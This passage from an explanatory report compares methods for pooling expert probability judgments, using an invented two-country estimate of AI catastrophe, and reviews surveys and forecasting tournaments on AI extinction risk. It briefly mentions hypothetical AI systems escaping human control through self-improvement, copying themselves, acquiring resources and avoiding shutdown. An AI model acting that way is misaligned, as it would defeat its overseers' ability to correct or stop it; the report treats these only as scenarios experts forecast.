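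Extremizing is especially risky here. Nobody can estimate *a* from past AI catastrophes, and a value that suits ordinary forecasts might not suit forecasts of catastrophe. The formula also treats 50% as the neutral starting point. If experts started with an estimate well below 0.5%, an answer of 0.5% could reflect evidence of danger, but extremizing would lower it.

Dietrich and List describe a multiplicative rule that adjusts for the panels' starting odds. If two panels start with the same odds o₀ and then see entirely separate evidence, the pooled odds are (o_A × o_B)/o₀. With a starting probability of 50%, the pooled probability of a catastrophe is 0.06%. With a starting probability of 0.1%, it is 36%, because both panels have then raised their estimates in response to evidence, and the rule combines the two increases. Two national panels would have read much of the same research, so neither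 result is credible as it stands. Dietrich and List prefer the geometric rule when experts share all their evidence, as they might after thorough discussion, and say that partly shared evidence requires a more complicated rule than either.

A fifth method, averaging percentiles, applies only to quantities, such as next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud. If Qᵢ(α) is expert *i*'s percentile at level α, the pooled percentile is

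Q(α) = w₁Q₁(α) + … + wₙQₙ(α)

A linear pool of the same answers averages probabilities instead. For every possible value *x*, it takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities that the true value is below *x*. Cooke and colleagues show that the two methods can give very different results. Suppose one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 1, and another's are 10 and 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. The linear pool spreads the probability between 0 and 11.

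The central estimate changes too. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives an example in which two experts have skewed distributions with medians of 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pooled distribution is 3. On the salmonella question described earlier, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was quite close to the true value of 200. Across 570 such questions, the average of the medians was typically 46% further from the truth than the median of an equally weighted pool.

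Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended averaging percentiles in 2013. One argument for this method is that a linear pool of perfectly calibrated experts produces a range that is too wide. But most experts' ranges are too narrow, so the extra width usually helps. If two panels' ranges don't overlap, averaging percentiles would also produce an apparently precise answer that both panels consider implausible.

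### No rule has every desirable property

Mathematicians have tried to choose between rules by listing the properties a good one should have. One is unanimity, meaning that if every expert gives the same probability, the pooled probability should be the same. Another is consistency when events are merged. Suppose a catastrophe can happen through either misuse of AI or loss of control over it, but not both. Pooling the experts' probabilities for each route and then adding the two results should give the same answer as adding each expert's two probabilities and then pooling the totals.

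Dividing catastrophe into separate causes does not change its total probability under the linear pool, but it can under the geometric mean. Suppose Country A's 10% consists of 1% for misuse and 9% for loss of control, while Country B's 0.5% consists of 0.45% for misuse and 0.05% for loss of control. With equal weight for each country, the linear pool gives 0.725% for misuse and 4.525% for loss of control. These add up to 5.25%, the same as pooling the countries' totals directly. To pool geometrically, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and scales the three means so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.7% for each cause, or 1.4% in total, whereas pooling the same judgments with only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, gives 2.3%.

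The geometric rule can even change the probability of an event when the experts agree on it. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Geometric pooling of the three outcomes gives a 52% chance of no rain. The rule preserves agreement only when the experts agree about every outcome.

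Medians fail the merging test more severely. Suppose one country's panel estimates a 6% risk, all from misuse, another estimates a 6% risk, all from loss of control, and a third estimates no risk. The median is 0% for misuse and 0% for loss of control, but 6% for a catastrophe of either kind.

A pooling rule should also give the same answer whether experts update their probabilities on new evidence before the analysts pool them, or the analysts pool first and update the result. This requirement is known as external Bayesianity. Suppose an AI system seizes control of a data center, and all fifty experts agree that this is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Country A's experts move from 10% to 53%, and Country B's from 0.5% to 4.8%. With the countries weighted equally, the linear pool of these new probabilities is 29%, but applying the same evidence to the earlier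 pool of 5.25% gives 36%. The geometric mean gives 19% in either order.

No rule can have all these properties unless it gives one expert all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew set out the argument in two steps. First, if a rule respects unanimity and pools each event using only the experts' probabilities for that event (which amounts to the merging requirement), it must be a linear pool. Second, a linear pool always gives the same answer whether the experts update on evidence before or after pooling only if one expert has all the weight. In the two-country case, the joint result would then be one country's estimate, either 10% or 0.5%.

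*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the linear-pool step requires more than two possible outcomes. For a single yes-or-no question, the geometric mean of odds has all the properties described so far. The conflict arises when governments want to know both whether a catastrophe will happen and how, since that question has more than two possible outcomes.

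How much this matters depends on how much one wants each property. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against the merging requirement with an example in which a man asks two political scientists whether former US president Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them took that possibility seriously, the man would have good reason to ignore that person's views on Nixon's address. A rule that uses only the answers about the address wastes this information. An elicitation could lose information in the same way if an expert's answers to related questions revealed a basic misunderstanding and the rule ignored those answers.

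There is also a case against requiring the same answer whether judgments are combined before or after new evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew think an expert who considered the evidence likely beforehand should get more weight. In the data-center example, Country A's panel considered the event about 1.8 times as likely as Country B's panel did. Raising A's weight from 50% to 65% in response makes the linear pool 36% in either order. This is reasonable if the pool represents doubt about which panel is right, but Country B would have to agree in advance that its weight could fall.

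The same doubt links events in the pooled judgment that every expert considers independent. Suppose the two panels give their usual figures for both a cyberattack disaster and an engineered pandemic, and all the experts treat the two as independent. A linear pool that weights the countries equally gives 5.25% for each disaster and 0.5% for both, nearly twice the 0.28% that independence implies. If one disaster occurred, it would suggest that Country A had been right, which raises the probability of the other. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a more serious fault than sensitivity to the order of evidence. Dietrich and List are less troubled, because experts may judge events independent by accident rather than because they understand the causes.

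*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) considers experts whose own probabilities don't add up. Linear pooling usually leaves the group's probabilities inconsistent too, while geometric pooling removes the inconsistency by rescaling. Analysts can also return the answers to the experts for correction. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* attributes to the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek the more radical objection that a pooled distribution isn't anyone's belief, so it need not behave like one person's.

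For rival governments, resistance to manipulation may matter more than mathematical elegance. With a geometric pool, whoever writes the questions can change the total by splitting an event into parts. With a linear pool, a government that holds an unpublished incident report can change the total by choosing whether to release it before or after the pooling. Exaggerated answers can distort both pools. If Country B's panel said 0.0005% instead of 0.5%, the equal-country geometric mean would fall from 2.3% to 0.07%, while the linear pool would barely change. If Country A's panel said 90% instead of 10%, the linear pool would rise to 45% and the geometric mean to 18%. A single answer of exactly zero makes a geometric pool zero, so the organizers would have to forbid zeros. The median resists exaggeration better, but only with at least three countries.

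### Counting experts or counting countries

"One expert, one vote" gives more weight to the country with the larger panel, even though it seems fair to individual experts. If Country B recruited another fifty experts who also said 0.5%, the linear pool would fall from 2.4% to 1.45%. Limiting the size of each panel would prevent this, but any limit also fixes the balance between countries, so the governments would in effect be negotiating national weights.

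The best argument for weighting panels by size is that more experts bring more knowledge, but this holds only if the experts are reasonably independent. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy. If the errors of any two experts from the same country have a correlation of ρ, the average of n such experts is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, Country B's forty experts are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones and Country A's ten to 1.82. Weighting the panels by these numbers gives a linear pool of 5.1%, close to the equal-country figure. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the pool is 4.2%. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI experts, but colleagues who attended the same universities and read the same journals are unlikely to make wholly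 independent errors. Country B's larger panel should therefore get much less extra weight than a head count would give it.

"One country, one vote" removes the incentive to send more experts, but a coalition can still gain influence by sending more countries. If Country B had three allies whose panels also said 0.5%, the linear pool across five countries would be 2.4%, the same as the head count of fifty experts. The rule also gives a country with three AI researchers the same influence as one with thirty thousand. A compromise is to weight each panel by the square root of its size. Country A then gets one-third of the weight and Country B two-thirds, for a linear pool of 3.7%. The choice of the square root is somewhat arbitrary, but it reduces the influence a country gains by recruiting extra experts.

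Governments that treat each country as a unit will usually pool within countries before pooling between them. With a linear pool, this affects only the weights, because each expert's final weight is their share of the national panel multiplied by the country's share of the total. With other rules, such as the median, pooling within countries first can change the result even when all experts have equal weight. Suppose three countries have nine experts each. In two of them, five experts say 0.5% and four say 10%, and in the third, all nine say 10%. The median of all 27 answers is 10%, because 17 experts gave that answer. But the three national medians are 0.5%, 0.5% and 10%, and their median is 0.5%.

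Using different rules within and across panels has a similar effect. If half of Country A's experts had said 1% and half 19%, their ordinary average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds would give 4.6%. Averaging the national figures would then give a joint estimate of 2.6% instead of 5.25%. The governments therefore need to agree on the rule for each stage. They should also publish the spread within each panel, because a national figure can hide a near-even split.

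Dietrich and List distinguish two purposes for pooling opinions. The procedural purpose is to represent everyone's opinions fairly, and the epistemic purpose is to make the best use of the evidence. They think linear pooling can be justified only on procedural grounds, while geometric and multiplicative pooling can be justified on epistemic grounds. A joint elicitation has both purposes. Giving countries equal weight is easy to defend as a fair compromise, but that doesn't show that 5.25% is the probability best supported by the evidence.

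### Should analysts combine rival models at all?

Nobody on either panel believes the combined estimate of 5.25%. Country A's experts might expect AI systems to improve themselves until people can no longer control them, while Country B's expect progress to slow and engineers to remain in charge. Morgan, an engineer who has conducted many elicitations on climate change, says in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014) that it is generally better to display the range of judgments than to combine them. He warns that a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view when experts use very different models of the science.

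Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, writing about climate policy, that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If forty out of fifty experts expect AI progress to slow, that doesn't make a slowdown 80% likely. Morgan selects experts to include every major school of thought, without trying to recruit a representative sample. The number from each school therefore reflects the organizer's choices, which makes a head count meaningless.

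Morgan warns most firmly against using combined distributions as inputs to a nonlinear model, such as one that multiplies quantities together. Suppose Country A's panel expects 100 successful cyberattacks a year costing $1 million each, and Country B's expects 10 costing $10 million each, so both expect a total of $100 million. If an analyst averages the two inputs separately, the model multiplies 55 attacks by $5.5 million each, for a total of $302.5 million. Two governments could avoid this error by running the model separately for each panel and comparing the totals, much as SaferAI's simulations do.

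Even without a pooled estimate, officials can test a policy under each view. The $50 billion safety rule is well worth its cost if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.5%, so the governments would know that their decision depended on whether AI progress will slow. A cheaper rule that is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1% would be worthwhile on either view, so they could adopt it without settling the disagreement.

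Supporters of a formula usually reply that officials who receive a range will combine the estimates anyway, informally. A minister with one decision to make may take the midpoint, choose the more familiar panel or remember only the higher number. None of these methods leaves a record that others can check. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that people generally consider their own judgments less biased than those of their opponents, so each government is likely to favor the end of the range it already believed. An explicit formula at least lets an outsider change a weight and see how the result changes.

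Analysts also have practical reasons to combine judgments. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* explains that health economists often need a single distribution as an input to a larger model. With several uncertain inputs, running every combination of expert views can produce more scenarios than a decision-maker can use. This explains why analysts so often ignore Morgan's advice, though it doesn't answer his objection about nonlinear models.

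Analysts can also publish both the range and the pool. The European Food Safety Authority did this in its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* from bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging. For each dose, it recorded the lowest and highest of the experts' cumulative probabilities, which form an envelope, and calculated an unweighted average. In the two-country case, the envelope is 0.5% to 10%, however many experts each country has. Elkin and Pettigrew find a rule for pooling opinions into a set of probabilities that has every property on their list, so the impossibility result applies only when the result must be a single number.

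But an envelope doesn't show which part of the range is most credible, and a single eccentric expert can make it very wide. In this case it also contains the 1% threshold for the $50 billion rule, so an official can't use it to decide whether to adopt the rule.

### The accountable integrator

American earthquake specialists developed another solution after a dispute over nuclear power plants. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the electricity industry, each used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at plants in the central and eastern United States. Their results differed widely at many sites. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that many of the problems in such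 studies came from procedure rather than seismology.

SSHAC made one person or a small team, called the integrator, responsible for the final distribution. The integrator must represent the center, body and range of the views that an informed technical community would hold, rather than count votes. The center is the best-supported value, the body is the region with most of the probability, and the range extends to unlikely but defensible values. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restated the target as technically defensible interpretations, so a model's inclusion must be justified by evidence rather than by how many experts favor it.

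The committee defined four levels of study. At the simplest, a small team works mainly from the published literature. The two most demanding levels use a series of workshops, where participants first agree on the important questions and the available data. Proponents of rival models then defend them and question one another. The integrators build a preliminary model, present it to the experts for criticism, revise it and record the reason for every weight. At the highest level, several evaluators each produce their own distribution, and an integrator combines them. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start so that the team can still correct mistakes.

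Experts must keep the roles of proponent and evaluator separate. A seismologist may argue for a favorite theory as a proponent, but as an evaluator must weigh rivals' theories as well. An AI expert could likewise argue in one session that AI systems will soon escape human control, and explain in the next what evidence would count against that view.

The integrators usually express the result as a logic tree, in which each branch is a model with a weight. Suppose they give Country A's account of runaway self-improvement a weight of 30% and Country B's account of slowing progress 70%. The mean risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%. This is the same arithmetic as a linear pool, but the weights apply to explanations instead of people, so recruiting another forty experts who share Country B's model would not change the result unless they brought new evidence. The integrators could also add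 a branch that neither panel proposed, such as one in which progress slows but criminals misuse existing systems.

European food safety experts used a similar idea in their *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, which concerned ways of killing pathogens in processed pig protein. After judging individually, they discussed what a "rational impartial observer" would conclude from the evidence and the debate. The organizers explained that this conclusion was neither an average nor a compromise in which some experts deferred to others. The organizers asked some experts, mainly those whose answers deviated most, to explain their reasoning, invited everyone to revise their answers, and then proposed a range for the group to accept or change.

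An integrator can recognize when forty people are repeating one argument, which no formula based only on their probabilities can do. But two competent integrators could give the same argument different weights. Written reasons and outside review let others challenge those weights but don't make them objectively correct. Earthquake specialists can test parts of their models against recorded earthquakes, whereas an AI integrator would have little more than early incidents and laboratory tests.

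Two rival governments may also doubt that any single integrator is impartial. Each could appoint its own team, with both teams attending the same workshops and producing separate distributions before seeing each other's results. If the teams still reported 10% and 0.5% after hearing the same experts, the governments could no longer attribute the gap to who sat on each panel. They could compare the two logic trees branch by branch to find where the teams had weighed the same evidence differently.

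## How risk estimates differ by discipline, employer and forecasting record

In the invented case, Country A's panel put the risk at 10% and Country B's put it at 0.5%, a twentyfold gap. Studies that group experts by profession or forecasting record, regardless of nationality, have found gaps more than half that size. Published figures differ partly because organizers asked different questions, but some of the spread remains when everyone answers the same one.

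### Extinction by 2100

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives the medians that Grace and colleagues list for each group, with intervals calculated by resampling the group's members.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
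| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts disagreed so much among themselves that the two groups' intervals overlap slightly. The nuclear and biological risk experts' median was five times the superforecasters', a smaller but statistically firmer difference. These experts specialized in dangers other than AI, so knowledge of AI can't be the whole reason the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters.

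Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of a less extreme event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates for such an event by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The superforecasters' median was more than five times their median for extinction, and the AI experts' was four times theirs.

### One survey, four wordings

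In their 2023 survey of published AI researchers, Grace and colleagues used four questions to ask about the worst outcomes. Everyone answered a general question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each person then received one of the other three questions at random, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

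| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or loss of power | 1,321 | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or loss of power | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or loss of power within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Yet the median answer to the question about control was 10%, against 5% for the other questions. The share was also higher for the narrower event, at 51% against 47%, when it should have been lower. That four-point difference could be chance in groups of this size. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the danger easier to picture.

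Wording affected the same researchers' forecasts of timing far more. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. The answer format also mattered. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away among people who named a year, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates.

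Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers at two of the same conferences used the same five outcomes and found a median of 2%, so even a repeated question can produce answers that differ by a factor of two or three.

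People who give high risk estimates can still be optimistic overall. About two-thirds of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Seniority made little difference. Among researchers with 10,000 or more citations, 56% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

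### What the 2026 panel expects

LEAP, the standing panel of AI experts, put similar questions to its members between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as one in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the overall medians, which are not conditional on either scenario.

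| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose one expert held all three median views for 2050 (a 2% risk overall, 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow) and considered only those two scenarios. That expert would be assigning a 25% chance to rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Certainty about the pace would move the estimate to 5% or 1%, so disagreement about pace could explain at most a fivefold difference between two such experts.

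The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median expert estimate was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the non-AI dangers substantial in themselves. Two experts could therefore agree on the chance of a devastating war but give different estimates of AI risk, because only one of them would attribute the war to AI.

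The order of the groups reversed for a much smaller event. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

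LEAP's results show how easily wording can mislead. The institute reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the organizers had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. An expert certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of colleagues would still call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. Critics, including titotal, objected, and the institute corrected the report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

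The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. In September, the institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population. Their median was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions evidently don't always give low estimates of catastrophe, although the 2022 results might suggest that they do. However, the models learned from much the same text, including years of argument about AI risk, so their forecasts are not independent.

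### Safety specialists, company researchers and officials

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in that field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5% and the highest was 95%.

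The organizers invited people prominent in the field, and the published figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers. The question covered any cause, not just AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

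Risk estimates differ by employer even within the safety field. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, noticed that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, had given much higher estimates than the other respondents.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with academics and industry staff. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite the paper's title, Field did not ask them for a probability of doom. The table gives average ratings for three of the statements.

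| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' estimates differ greatly from those of academics and industry staff, which are nearly the same as each other. The small difference between academics and industry staff could easily be due to chance. But the published percentages imply that only about eight safety researchers and 14 industry staff took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the work.

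In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. LEAP's forecasts suggest that this disagreement about pace would change a typical expert's risk estimate by a factor of a few.

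Other surveys can't be converted into a probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not center on an existential threat. This result is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly spread false information and has a 5% chance of ending humanity may well name false information as the greater worry. In the 2023 author survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

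In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people with US national security experience. Nearly half had worked in the defense department and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That figure depends on both respondents' risk estimates and their tolerance for risk, so a person who estimates 2% and tolerates 1% counts the same as one who estimates 40% and tolerates 20%.

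Policy preferences raise a similar problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These results are hard to compare because the 2023 question offered no option to stop and asked what would make people optimistic, not what they wanted anyone to do. Researchers may also have grown more worried since 2023. Even so, someone can favor a slowdown because of job losses or false information while thinking extinction very unlikely.

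### How much of the gap comes from the question?

LEAP's experts answered several questions in one survey, so their medians show how much an estimate can move when the people stay the same.

| What changes | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (by 2050) | Over 10% of humanity dies: 2% | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage: 62% | 31 |
| Deadline (over 10% of humanity dies) | By 2030: 0.3% | By 2100: 5% | 17 |
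| AI progress (over 10% of humanity dies by 2050) | Slow: 1% | Rapid: 5% | 5 |

Two headlines could therefore report figures thirty times apart even though both came from the same experts. The Delphi study of 272 experts counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, which is why its probabilities look so high next to LEAP's figures for the death of a tenth of humanity.

The summit's 25% and LEAP's 5% by 2100 also concern different events. An expert might give 2% to extinction by AI, 15% to a future in which AI takes permanent control but most people survive, and 1% to extinction by other means. That expert would answer 18% to the summit's question and could consistently answer 5% to LEAP's. The difference in wording could explain much of the gap between the two groups, although nobody has asked both groups both questions.

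People still disagree considerably about the worst outcomes when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the general existential-risk experts' median for extinction by AI was 12.5 times the superforecasters'. In the invented case, Country A's 10% was 20 times Country B's 0.5%. If one government chose specialists in existential risk and its rival chose generalists with good forecasting records, their choices could produce more than half of that gap, even if nationality had no effect on anyone's opinion.

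The groups nearly agree on less extreme questions. LEAP's experts gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance, and its superforecasters gave it 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also pass the 50-death threshold. The experts' medians for 2050, 2% for such a catastrophe and 62% for passing the threshold, therefore suggest that they expect about one in thirty futures with a serious AI accident to also include a global catastrophe. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not equal the typical expert's own ratio. Panelists' written reasons suggest that much of the dispute is about this step from accident to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to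 prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident of that.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2022 tournament had mostly failed to change participants' minds, so in spring 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

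A group worried about AI and a group of skeptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over two months, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which still left the worried group's median more than 160 times the skeptics'. Lohn's example of two groups who might agree on the evidence for catastrophe uses the same starting figures.

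The participants also proposed cruxes, which are questions that will have an answer by 2030 and ought to affect people's estimates for 2100. For each crux, they estimated how likely each answer was and how high the risk would be given that answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

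The skeptics' and the worried group's estimates were much closer over a longer horizon and with a broader definition of harm. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Many of the skeptics evidently took the danger seriously but did not expect a catastrophe this century.

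Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. Most of the gap came from different expectations about the longer term, and only a small part from differences over what would happen by 2030. Some of it seemed to reflect broader differences in how the participants thought about the world. Because the organizers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The project is better evidence about whether debate can close such a gap, which it mostly failed to do among these 22 people.

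### Why experts still disagree

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference in risk estimates between people who work on AI safety and everyone else, because few people join a field devoted to a danger they consider negligible. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 25% and the other 950 put it at 2%. If 40% of the worried researchers and 2% of the others move into AI safety, the safety field will have 20 people who say 25% and 19 who say 2%. The median estimate will be 25% in the safety field and 2% across the whole profession, even though working in safety has not changed anyone's estimate.

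Selection may also lower the superforecasters' estimates. They earned the title by doing well on short-term questions, many of which are best answered by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. A person who habitually predicts little change would score well in most years and would also give a low probability of extinction. Whether this habit is a bias or good judgment depends on whether AI will behave like the subjects of those earlier questions.

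Field favors **familiarity with the arguments** as the explanation. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first.

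Field's survey also included an experiment that avoids this problem. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned of the dangers of advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. One short passage is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. But eight weeks of reading and discussion also had little effect on Rosenberg's participants, so lack of exposure seems unlikely to be the main cause.

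The author survey is less helpful than it first appears. People who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median on the extinction question. In one appendix table, 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. A group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%, so at least one of these tables must be wrong. Grace and colleagues also warn that concern may lead people to think more about AI, rather than the reverse.

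A difference in the **base rates** forecasters use, meaning how often comparable events have happened before, fits the results better. A forecaster who starts from history will notice that no technology has ever destroyed humanity and that people usually respond to danger, and so will require very strong evidence for a high estimate. Someone who thinks that nothing in history resembles a machine more capable than people has no such starting point. The large gaps appear only for events without precedent. For accidents that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, which have many historical comparisons, the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts.

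Bayes' rule explains why such a gap can persist despite a great deal of shared evidence. After the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' estimate was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and the worried group's was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose both groups then saw a warning sign and agreed that it was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. The skeptics would move to 1.2% and the worried group to 71%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The worried group's odds would still be 208 times the skeptics', because multiplying both odds by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

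**Interest** is the explanation rival governments are most likely to suspect, but the evidence for it is weak. Company staff in the author survey did not give lower estimates than academics, although relatively few company staff replied. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Because the signatories chose to sign, they may not be typical of their colleagues. They also gave no probability and asked only for the ability to slow down, under arrangements that would bind competitors too. Still, people who cared only about their companies' sales would be unlikely to sign such a statement.

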